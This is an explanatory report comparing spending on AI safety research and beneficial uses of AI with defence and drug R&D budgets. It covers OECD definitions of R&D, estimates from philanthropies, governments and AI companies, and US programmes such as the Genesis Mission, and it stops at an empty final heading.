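# Funding for AI safety and beneficial AI compared with defence and drug research

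## What counts as research spending, and the argument from the gap

AI safety research is research meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and it is a small field by the standards of government science. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey by a platform for charitable grants, covers funders who together gave a little under $0.6 billion in 2025 and expect to give about $1.9 billion in 2026. Defence research and drug research together run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The United States alone put $143.3 billion into military research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) in 2025, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). (The Department of War is a secondary name for the US Department of Defense.)

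People who see these figures together often conclude that society should spend far more on AI safety, and that the money could come from one of the larger budgets. Whether that follows depends partly on what the figures count and partly on premises that comparing budgets cannot establish.

### Research and development

Statisticians in most countries define research and development (R&D) using the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The manual defines R&D as creative and systematic work that adds to knowledge or devises new applications of it. To qualify, a project must aim at new findings, start from original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget, and lead to results that other people could use or reproduce.

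The manual divides R&D into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge of underlying phenomena with no particular use in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product or process, and produces some new knowledge as well. The work need not follow this order, since development can raise questions for basic research, and a single team may do all three.

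In the table below, the drug examples come from the OECD, the weapons examples are lines in the US Army's budget with their 2026 totals, and the AI examples are hypothetical projects that fit the same definitions.

| Stage | AI | Weapons | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Study how a language model stores facts in its internal activity | Electronic warfare basic research ($94.9 million) | Develop a new way to classify the sequences of immunoglobulins, the proteins that act as antibodies |
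| Applied research | Look for signals in that activity that predict false answers | Long-range precision fires technology ($114.3 million) | Find ways to tell apart the antibodies for various diseases |
| Experimental development | Build a monitor from those signals and test it on a working product | Hypersonics, at the prototype stage ($25.0 million) | Synthesise the antibody for one disease and test it in patients who have agreed to an experimental treatment |

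When comparing budgets, what counts as R&D matters more than how it is divided into stages. For example, after a new fighter bomber passes its first flight tests, the air force may need up to ten more airframes to fit it into a larger air defence system. The OECD counts much of that integration work as experimental development. R&D ends once the system works and the maker produces a trial batch for operational use, and it resumes only if the trials reveal problems that need new experimental work. The boundary is clearer for drug research. By convention, the first three phases of clinical trials, which come before a drug's approval, count as R&D. Trials after approval count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance.

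Software is harder to classify. A software project counts as R&D only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance, which rules out routine debugging, customisation and standard security checks. The same rule would include only some AI safety work. Inventing a new test for dangerous behaviour is R&D, while running an established test on each new model before release looks more like the routine blood test that the manual excludes. Both make AI safer, and a funder's accounts may well not separate them.

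Much of the work in military budgets is near the boundary of what counts as research. The US budget for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) has eight categories, numbered 6.1 to 6.8. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the first three make up the science and technology budget and took 13% of the main RDT&E appropriation in 2025. The largest share, 37%, went to category 6.7, which funds upgrades to systems already in the field or cleared for full production. Since the 2017 fiscal year, the White House budget office has left 6.7 and 6.8 out of its total for federal R&D to match international standards, according to the Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). "US defence research" can therefore mean all of RDT&E, R&D as defined by international standards, or science and technology alone, and the largest of these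 is several times the smallest.

### Requests, pledges and purchases

Even under a single definition of research spending, a government's research budget has several versions. The OECD distinguishes seven stages, from the first forecasts through the proposal to the legislature, the vote and any later amendments, to the money that agencies commit and then pay out. Three of these come up most often in public debate: the request, the enacted budget and actual spending.

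An enacted budget can differ greatly from the request. For 2026, President Trump requested $27.0 billion for R&D at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, a cut of 41%. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress gave the agency $19.6 billion more than he had requested, which left its research funding about 1% higher than the year before. The request was therefore a poor measure of American medical research funding that year.

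The error can also be in the opposite direction. The Department of War's RDT&E request for 2027 is $343.7 billion, more than twice the actual figure for 2025. Of that request, $124.9 billion is mandatory funding, which depends on a separate budget law outside the yearly appropriations acts. Congress had passed neither of the main defence bills for 2027 when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them in summer 2026. Even the "actual" figure for one year can include money from the year before, because Congress lets the military commit RDT&E money over two years.

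On the AI side, the usual problem is that figures are pledges rather than money spent. Figures for a single funder can differ widely, as they do for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company behind ChatGPT. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, cites a commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", with no end date, and expects the foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across four programmes. AI resilience is one of the four, and the safety of AI models is one of three areas within it. Manifund estimates that the foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and will give $250 million in 2026, though on 1 November it had still not published a list of those grants. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that the nonprofit's grants for all purposes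 totalled $7.6 million in 2024.

So a writer could find a document to support crediting this funder with $25 billion, $1 billion, $250 million or nothing. Only the last two figures are estimates of a year's giving to AI safety.

Ordinary multi-year grants raise a milder version of the problem. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, has granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. A yearly comparison should count roughly half in each year. Under a similar OECD rule for governments, a programme that a legislature authorises once but budgets over several years counts in the years in which it is budgeted. Defence figures need the same care, because a 2025 law gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion that it can spend until September 2029.

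The headline national figure in the OECD's system covers all R&D performed in a country during a given period, and the system records separately who paid for it. A missile company working on a government contract does research with public money, while a drug company that pays for a trial out of its sales uses private money. The difference matters because a legislature can redirect its own appropriations but can change a company's research budget only by taxing or regulating it.

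Mixing the two kinds of record can also lead to double counting. Suppose a government institute has a budget of 10 million, of which 3 million is contract research for outside clients. The OECD counts only 7 million as government funding, because the other 3 million already appears in the clients' budgets. AI safety philanthropy has the same problem on a smaller scale. Large foundations give to regranting organisations, which pass the money on, and Manifund warns that some sums appear twice in its table for this reason.

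Equipment bought for research, such as a telescope or a mass spectrometer, counts towards a government's R&D budget. The OECD recommends listing it separately where possible, because large, irregular purchases distort comparisons between years. Buying finished weapons is procurement and should be excluded from R&D, but budget titles do not always follow this distinction. The 2027 RDT&E request includes $2.1 billion labelled procurement for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

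For AI, the equivalent is the data centre, where the same chips can train a new model, run safety experiments and answer customers' questions. The OECD considered a similar case, the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, which both tests a design and sells electricity. It decided to count only the extra cost of the experimental part. Applied to AI companies, that rule would exclude most of the computing they use to serve customers. It would also require figures for how much computing they use for research and how much of that is for safety research.

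### Safety, capability and beneficial use

That further division depends on what the research is for. AI safety research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it), evaluation (such as testing whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon) and safeguards against misuse. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example through a new training method that lets a model finish longer programming tasks. A beneficial application uses AI for a public good such as health, science or education. The OpenAI Foundation's Alzheimer's programme, for example, aims to map the pathways of the disease and find biological markers for it, which may save lives without making any AI system safer.

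Sorting by purpose follows the OECD's practice. If a defence ministry pays to develop a fuel cell for remote military posts, the project counts as defence research, even though the technology concerns energy. By the same logic, the Alzheimer's work is health research that uses AI.

Research purposes can overlap. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. He defines capability research as work that advances the frontier and safety research as work that builds knowledge to reduce later hazards, but he allows that safety work may also advance capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer in some respects and also makes it a better product.

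Choices about scope can change a total substantially. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, an early count from 2017, included only organisations that worked explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. It left out possibly relevant work on verification and control in mainstream computer science because the relevance and budgets of that work were hard to assess. A broad label can instead raise a total. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" category covers children's wellbeing and preparation for natural disease outbreaks as well as model testing.

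### The argument in four premises

Knight Lee makes a blunt version of the argument from the gap in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers. He compares a US military budget of about $800 billion with roughly $0.1 billion for AI safety, a ratio of 8,000 to one. He argues that a government that spends this way must also believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller than the risk from war, which hardly any expert believes. His AI figure is now out of date, and his military figure covers the whole defence budget, not only research. The form of the argument does not depend on either number, but it does depend on an assumption he states in a footnote, that extra spending reduces risk about as well in one field as in the other.

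*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* instead starts with the amount that would be worth spending on AI safety if people cared only about themselves. It then adds modest altruism, calibrated to foreign aid budgets, which are evidence of what people will give up to save strangers. This more than doubles the optimal spending.

Readers of Lee's letter objected at several different points. One replied that the right ratio of spending on two causes need not match the ratio of the risks. Another wanted to know what the money would buy, and insisted that only concrete plans "translate into a budget". A third suspected that more spending would speed AI up instead of making it safer. These objections are easier to weigh once the argument is laid out in steps. As a case for moving money from defence or drug research to AI safety, it needs four premises:

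1. The gap is large. This is false if the difference mostly disappears once both sides use the same definition of research, the same year and the same budget stage.
2. The gap shows that AI safety is underfunded. This is false if AI safety already receives about as much as its risks and its research opportunities justify, however much other fields receive.
3. More money would produce more useful research. This is false if the field lacks the people, ideas or computing power to turn extra money into findings that reduce the danger.
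4. The money can be moved at an acceptable cost. This is false if the defence or drug research given up would have been worth more than the safety research gained, or if nobody has the power to make the transfer.

The first premise is a question of measurement, and the definitions above mostly settle how to answer it. The second concerns whether a budget is too small, which even careful statistics cannot establish. The OECD states in the foreword to its manual that advice on whether policy targets are appropriate is beyond the manual's scope. The third concerns what an additional dollar would achieve, which may differ from the average result of past spending.

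The fourth premise is needed only to justify moving money within a fixed total. Someone who accepts the first three premises but rejects the fourth can still favour new money for AI safety from taxes, philanthropy or AI companies, but would have to defend the cost of raising it.

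## How much is spent on AI safety research

Philanthropists, governments and AI companies all pay for AI safety research. Philanthropists publish many of their grants, and the British government publishes a budget for its AI Security Institute. Figures for company spending are mostly outside estimates, and the main method leaves out most computing costs. These estimates are the least reliable part of any total for the field, and also the part that affects it most, since the companies could be spending more than everyone else combined.

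### Philanthropic grants

Manifund's survey lists what each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and is likely to give in 2026. The entries as of August 2026 add up to $554 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026, a little below the survey's later totals.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Manifund's estimate |
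| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimated share of $1 billion planned for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Plan stated in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Midpoint of an announced $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| Five smaller funders | 19 | 30 | Various, with no 2026 figure for two of the five |
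| Total | 554 | 1,780 | |

Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for most of the 2025 total. Manifund estimated Coefficient's contribution at $400 million by adding up 226 grants that it lists publicly under two of its funds. Coefficient also makes unpublished grants, so the true figure may be higher, but it cannot exceed the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient gave to all causes in 2025.

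The 2026 column is much less certain. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and Manifund doubled that $177 million increase to estimate the full year. If the increase included one or two very large gifts, doubling it counts them twice.

Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation's AI safety funding may include work outside AI safety. The foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 and had announced $130 million in grants by August. The estimate is a quarter of the planned total, the same amount the AI resilience programme would get if the foundation split its money evenly among four programmes. If Manifund reached its figure this way, it covers everything in the resilience programme, including work on how AI affects young people.

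The double counting that Manifund warns of has little effect on the totals. Even if every dollar from the five smaller funders was already counted elsewhere in the table, removing that money would cut the 2025 total by $19 million and the 2026 total by $30 million.

Timing matters more, because many grants last longer than a year. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, mentions an $11 million grant from 2021 that paid for five years of work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. When giving grows quickly, the grants made in a year exceed what researchers spend in that year. If every grant in the table covered two years, researchers would receive half of the 2025 money and half of the 2026 money during 2026, or about $1.2 billion instead of $1.78 billion.

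Not all of this money pays for research. The investor Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives priority to efforts to restrict AI, such as liability laws and certification of data centres. BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, began as a training organisation. Macroscopic includes the welfare of AI systems in its AI safety interests, although this is a different subject from preventing harm by those systems. Manifund's table does not separate research from advocacy, training or policy work. If half of the money went to research, which is only a guess, the 2025 figure would fall to $277 million.

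### Governments and universities

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its planned budget for the 2025/26 financial year is about $86 million (£66 million, at $1.30 to the pound), according to *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The planned budget then falls to about $78 million (£60 million) a year until 2029/30, which is meant to maintain the institute's current operations.

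Over the four years from 2026/27, the institute is due to receive 0.4% of DSIT's R&D budget of about $76 billion (£58.5 billion). DSIT's R&D budget will grow faster than inflation, while the institute's will lose value as prices rise. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may differ from final spending, so they should be grouped with enacted or planned budgets rather than actual spending.

The institute also funds outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a programme of $6.5 million (£5 million) with grants of up to $260,000 (£200,000) each, enough for at least 25 projects. The total here leaves this money out because the institute's budget may already include it.

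It also leaves out the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the EU's AI Office and defence agencies' research on reliable AI. Total government spending is therefore at least as high as the British figure.

Public money also reaches AI safety through universities, but estimates of the amount depend heavily on which academics are counted. McAleese estimates that academic funders contribute about $1 million in a normal year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The low end counts only academics connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and has long funded AI safety. The high end includes other academics whose work is relevant.

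McAleese also cites a competing estimate that academia contributes about as much as that movement does. It assumes that universities do so much research on transparency and robustness (making systems work reliably in unfamiliar conditions) that the total would be large even if only a small fraction counted as relevant to AI safety. He is more cautious because he believes philanthropists already fund most of the academic groups that work explicitly on AI safety.

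Spending on AI safety research is hard to measure because some programmes fund it alongside other work. In 2022 Britain's national research funder announced about $150 million (£117 million) for doctoral training in AI, enough for at least 500 students. Their subjects range from agriculture and defence to "responsible and trustworthy AI". Some students in the last group will do work that any safety researcher would recognise as safety research, so an estimate should include part of the programme's budget but not all of it.

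Joint programmes can also lead to double counting. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so only $15 million was new public money.

### AI companies

To estimate what companies spend, McAleese asks what their safety teams would cost if they were independent nonprofits. The formula is simple:

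Yearly cost = number of safety staff × average gross salary × 2

The multiplier of two accounts for costs beyond salary. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30%, and offices, travel and computing add more. McAleese checked the figure against the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. He then applied the method to four companies, the smallest of which was Conjecture, a start-up founded in 2022.

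| Company | All staff | Safety staff | Gross salary | Cost per person | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 21 | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

The midpoint of each staff range gives an estimate of $5 million for DeepMind, $7.5 million for OpenAI, $15 million for Anthropic and $3 million for Conjecture, for a total of $30.5 million. McAleese's own model, which allows for uncertainty in the inputs, gives $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

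The result is sensitive to the multiplier. Gross salaries for the four teams total about $17 million at the middle of each range. Applying the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ratio gives a total of $27 million, and applying Redwood's gives $55 million. The method's main flaw is that both ratios come from small nonprofits, while an AI company can give its safety researchers far more computing power than a charity could afford. McAleese calls his estimate conservative for this reason.

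The omission has become more serious as computing costs have grown. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows $8.945 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) notes that this is the company's largest operating expense. An amended filing added the third quarter, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts total expenses for the first nine months at $34.5 billion, more than half of it for computing and infrastructure.

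These sums do not measure research spending, because they also include computing for paying customers. The research group Epoch AI has tried to separate the two for Anthropic, using figures reported by the news site The Information to divide the company's 2025 spending into R&D compute, other compute and remaining costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents similar estimates for five leading developers, divided into research, training and inference (running a finished model). Readers can use these figures to estimate how much computing goes to R&D, but the figures do not separate safety research from capability research.

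Spending on compute is also an imprecise measure of how much research is done. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic bought computing power that quarter under short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. At higher prices, a safety team's spending could rise even if it ran the same experiments as before.

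Older figures give some idea of how much the salary method misses. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023, around the time of McAleese's staff estimates. Safety staff then made up 6% to 24% of Anthropic's employees. If they had used the same share of its compute, their computing alone would have cost $26 million to $106 million, compared with McAleese's estimate of $6.2 million to $32 million for the whole team.

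That calculation probably overstates their use. Part of the $433 million paid for computing that served customers, and training a new model usually takes far more computing than studying an existing one. But even a third of the calculated amount would have roughly doubled McAleese's estimate for the company.

Anthropic's share of safety staff was also unrepresentative of the industry. In McAleese's table, safety staff made up between 0.3% and 1.6% of employees at DeepMind and OpenAI. These percentages are of all staff, including sales and administration, and safety staff would have made up a larger share of R&D staff.

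AI companies also fund some outside researchers. In late 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in safety grants, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a fund of the same size. Both figures come from single announcements, not yearly budgets.

### A range for 2025 and 2026

About $640 million of the 2025 total is documented: $554 million in philanthropic grants and $86 million for the British institute. The range around this figure depends on the assumptions listed in the table below.

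| Source of money | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026, expected ($ billion) | Low and high assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 0.28–0.55 | 0.89–1.78 | Half or all of the grants pay for research |
| Governments and universities | 0.09–0.15 | 0.08–0.14 | The British institute plus McAleese's low or high academic estimate |
| AI companies | 0.03–0.7 | 0.03–2.8 | McAleese's $32 million, or 5% of Anthropic's compute doubled to include other companies |
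| Total | 0.4–1.4 | 1.0–4.7 | |

The high figure for companies uses Josh You's growth rate of four times a year, which implies that Anthropic spent about $7 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and will spend about $28 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is plausible because the company spent almost $19 billion in the first nine months of that year. The high figure assumes that 5% of this spending goes to safety research and that all other AI companies together spend as much as Anthropic. Five per cent is slightly below the smallest share of Anthropic's staff that McAleese assigned to safety. Neither assumption comes from a company's accounts.

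The range is weakly supported, and the actual total could lie outside it. The high figure for company spending in 2026 is nearly 90 times the low one. Each additional percentage point of Anthropic's compute counted as safety research would add about $280 million, more than three times the British institute's annual budget. Spreading multi-year grants over the years they cover would lower the philanthropic figures, while including other governments' spending would raise the total.

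The year 2025 is better for comparison with other fields, because most of its philanthropic figure consists of grants that funders have already made. The 2026 figure depends heavily on funders' plans.

### What counts as safety research

Three kinds of work near the edge of the definition could move these totals further.

**Training models to follow instructions.** OpenAI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. McAleese lists the method among the companies' contributions to AI safety. Companies also use it to help make chatbots useful enough to sell. Under a definition based on purpose, safety research includes studying why such training fails, or how a model might learn to deceive the people rating it, but not routine training of the next product.

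Counting routine instruction training as safety spending could add more to the total than everything else combined. If, hypothetically, this training took 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2026, counting it would add about $2.8 billion, more than all the philanthropic funding for AI safety expected that year. A company could therefore report a very large safety budget without doing any more safety research.

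**Cybersecurity.** Work to stop people using AI models to break into computer systems fits the definition because it guards against misuse, but protecting a hospital's network from ordinary hackers does not, even if the defenders use AI. Funders often put both under one heading. Manifund lists cybersecurity as one of four concerns in the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, along with biosecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. If the expected $250 million were divided evenly, model safety would receive about $62 million, and model safety and cybersecurity together would receive $125 million. Counting only model safety, instead of the full $250 million, would lower the 2026 philanthropic total by about 11%.

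The British institute's work has a similar mix of aims. Government Technology describes the institute's Challenge Fund as a way to protect critical systems and prevent misuse, but also to increase public confidence in AI and encourage businesses to adopt it.

Routine tests of each new model before launch probably fall outside the OECD's definition of R&D. If half of the British institute's budget paid for such tests, leaving them out would lower the government figure by about $43 million. The effect could be larger for companies. At McAleese's cost of $600,000 per person, 100 people running such tests would add $60 million a year, not counting computing costs.

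Comparison with drug research supports including these evaluations. Drug companies run clinical trials before approval partly because regulators require them, yet those trials count as R&D, so excluding every required test of an AI model would apply a stricter rule to AI. However, a clinical trial tests a new substance whose effects are unknown, while an AI evaluation may repeat a standard set of questions. A reasonable compromise is to include the design of new evaluations and the investigation of unexpected results, but exclude routine repetition.

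### Growth since 2017 and money still to come

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* put spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. (McAleese gives the 2017 figure as about $9 million.) The philanthropic total for 2025 is roughly 50 times the $10.5 million forecast. The two are only loosely comparable, because the earlier count covered the budgets of organisations working on existential risk from superintelligence and included estimated company spending, while the 2025 total covers grants in a broader category.

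Most of the growth in AI safety funding is recent. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in 2023, by McAleese's count, and its successor gave nearly nine times as much in 2025. Manifund expects funding to grow by more than $1.2 billion in 2026.

Much larger sums may follow, because many people who own shares in AI companies intend to give money away. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to MarketWatch. At $1.5 trillion, each 1% of the company that the founders own would add about $12 billion to their pledges, nearly seven times what philanthropists are expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

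Employees' donations could add to this. Nolan reports that Anthropic recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges in the third quarter of 2026 for a programme that matches its employees' gifts to charity. In the accounts she describes, the money is not earmarked for AI safety. Most of the company's shares had yet to reach the public market. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, fewer than 3% of them from existing shareholders.

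None of this is annual spending on AI safety research, because the founders would first have to transfer or sell shares, choose AI safety over other causes, and find projects worth funding. The shares could lose value in the meantime. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency fortune, gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The FTX exchange went bankrupt that November, and many recipients had to return donations received after 11 August.

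## How much is spent on beneficial uses of AI

Some funders of AI safety research also fund beneficial applications, such as using AI to find drugs or forecast storms. There is no agreed total for this spending, mainly because "beneficial" can describe the funder's intention, the field where people use the AI, or the AI's actual effect. Choosing a different definition can change the total by billions of dollars.

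### Three tests of "beneficial"

| Case | Funder's intention | Field of use | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's AI for drug discovery | Unclear: the company wants to treat disease and make a profit | Counts as health | Unknown until clinical trials end, years later |
| A general chatbot that doctors use | Does not count: the developer built it to sell to anyone | Counts in part, for the medical share of its use | Counts only where patients fare better |
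| A public AI tool for weather forecasting | Counts as a public service | Counts as science or public safety | Counts if forecasts improve and people act on them |

The chatbot could change the total the most. If the total counts spending by field of use, someone has to estimate how much of the chatbot's use is medical. Anthropic may spend about $28 billion on computing in 2026, so each 1% of that classed as medical use would add $280 million. If the total counts spending by effect, the same money is included only where the chatbot helps doctors treat patients better. A hospital might find that the chatbot saves time on letters but causes mistakes in diagnosis.

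The tests give mostly the same result for the weather tool, though a better storm warning saves lives only if it reaches people who can get to safety. The same forecast may also help energy traders make profits, which few people would call a public good.

The totals below are based on the funder's stated purpose, which the OECD also uses in classifying research. The effect of the spending matters most to anyone deciding where to spend, but legislatures and foundations set budgets before they know the results. The totals exclude companies' own spending because including it would count drug discovery twice.

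Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a drug, including $5 million on the AI that designed the molecule. National statistics record the $100 million as drug R&D. Someone measuring beneficial AI might count the $5 million, or the full $100 million because AI made the programme possible. Either way, a table comparing AI with drug research would include the same money in both categories. Public grants for AI in medicine raise the same problem because they are also part of medical research budgets.

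### American public money

President Trump requested $2.8 billion for AI R&D across federal agencies in 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). This is the broadest official figure, but it is too broad to measure spending on beneficial uses because it includes defence agencies, work on AI security, and capability research to make AI better at planning and reasoning. It is also a request, not an enacted budget.

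The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research outside medicine, spends about $700 million a year on training AI researchers and building infrastructure for them. That figure comes from *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), in which AAU, an association of research universities, argues for the agency's funding. NSF's own plans show a small shift towards applications. For 2026, it requested $50 million for AI in its biology directorate, up from $20 million planned for 2024, while AI funding in its computer science directorate would fall from $342 million to $285 million.

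The largest new programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to it. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026) does not break this sum down by agency or year.

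Individual agencies have announced about $2.4 billion of it. The table below combines figures from Skinner (2026) and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

| Agency | Amount | Period | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | Over $200 million | 2026 | "On track" to commit |
| Department of War | Over $1.3 billion | 2027 | Planned, before Congress had passed a 2027 budget |
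| Department of Energy | Over $250 million | Three years for the largest award | Awarded to 278 projects |
| NSF | $400 million | Four years | Awarded to 20 laboratories that scientists can run remotely |
| NSF | $183 million | Not announced | $83 million awarded for data centres and planning grants, $100 million open to proposals |
| NASA | Over $100 million | "Next few years" | Estimate by the agency's head |

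The National Institutes of Health joined with a programme called Bio Genesis, which covers childhood cancer, chronic disease and drug discovery, but Skinner reports no sum for it. In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

More than 60% of the $2.4 billion would come from the Department of War. Some of the department's money is meant for protection, such as the $30 million in 2026 and $150 million in 2027 planned for a biosecurity computing system. However, the mission's goals also include faster design and testing of nuclear weapon components. A comparison with defence research should therefore count the department's contribution as defence funding.

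### New money and relabelled money

The executive order that launched Genesis committed no funding, AIP reported. The Department of Energy then announced $320 million, mainly for a shared computing and data platform, followed by a $294 million competition that led to the July awards. Most of this money came from the department's regular budget, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP.

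Some of the money was new. A 2025 budget law gave the department $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for its nuclear security agency. Even if all $265 million went into those two rounds, it would cover 43% of their cost.

Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, argues that the $320 million was existing funding under a new name. It included $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running scientific computing programme, and $16 million for the DIII-D fusion experiment, both older than Genesis. As he understands it, the department took the money for the later competition from other offices' research budgets and then invited those offices to compete for it. According to Zhang, Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds.

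Relabelling can mean two things. If SciDAC continues the same work under an AI heading, spending on AI for science has not risen. If an office has to drop a chemistry project to pay for an AI project, spending on AI has risen, but total research spending has not.

The 2027 budget request was closer to the second case. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing and a $1.11 billion cut to the department's Office of Science. After smaller changes elsewhere, the science offices together would gain only $116 million, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Biological and environmental research, which once supported the Human Genome Project, would fall from $854 million to $396 million.

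Accounts differ on where the $1.2 billion would come from, but under either one it would not be new money. The committee describes it as a transfer from the Office of Science, while AIP appears to trace it to money that Congress had already approved for hydrogen energy. The House's spending bill rejected the plan, raising the Office of Science's funding to $8.53 billion and giving the new office nothing.

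The rest of the $5 billion raises similar doubts. Scientific American reports that it will come from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies as total federal research funding is set to decline. The administration requested $4.0 billion for NSF for 2027, $4.8 billion less than Congress approved for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

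The Department of Energy (2026) reports that private partners have promised Genesis at least $800 million on top of federal budgets. Not all of this is cash. Google's share, for example, is $40 million in cloud credits and AI use, which may cost Google less than their stated price.

### Europe and philanthropy

European figures are harder to use. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, counts about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts across Europe from 2013 to 2024. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion of this, including $454 million in 2024, and Germany accounted for $505 million.

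These contracts cover every use of AI, so software for a tax office would count alongside a tool for diagnosing cancer. They also leave out research grants, which the survey includes in its American total of $20.4 billion for the same years. The figures therefore cannot show whether Europe spends less than the United States on AI for science. The European Commission launched a strategy for AI in science in October 2025, but that alone does not show how much Europe spends on it.

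The OpenAI Foundation announced the largest philanthropic plan, $1 billion for all causes, in March 2026 and has since written that it is "well on [its] way". According to Taylor, the billion includes early spending towards the foundation's $25 billion commitment, so adding the two sums would count some money twice.

Manifund estimates that $250 million of the billion will go to AI safety, which would leave at most $750 million for beneficial applications. The actual figure for 2026 could be much lower, because the foundation had announced little of the money by August. Its team was still small when it advertised more than 20 jobs, including a head of grant operations.

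Some of the remaining money may not pay for AI. The OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 American community groups in December 2025, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The grants were unrestricted, so groups could spend them on rent or salaries. A second round of $9.5 million went to organisations that use AI, and the foundation has committed another $50 million to the fund for 2026.

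If the Department of Energy's and NASA's Genesis money covers three years and NSF's covers four, civilian agencies would be spending about $0.4 billion a year on the mission, including the relabelled funds. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's $750 million gives a rough total of $1.2 billion for 2026. Replacing the Genesis figure with the whole federal request for AI R&D raises the total to about $3.6 billion, but that includes defence work and capability research. Both totals leave out Europe and every other foundation.

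### What the market already pays for

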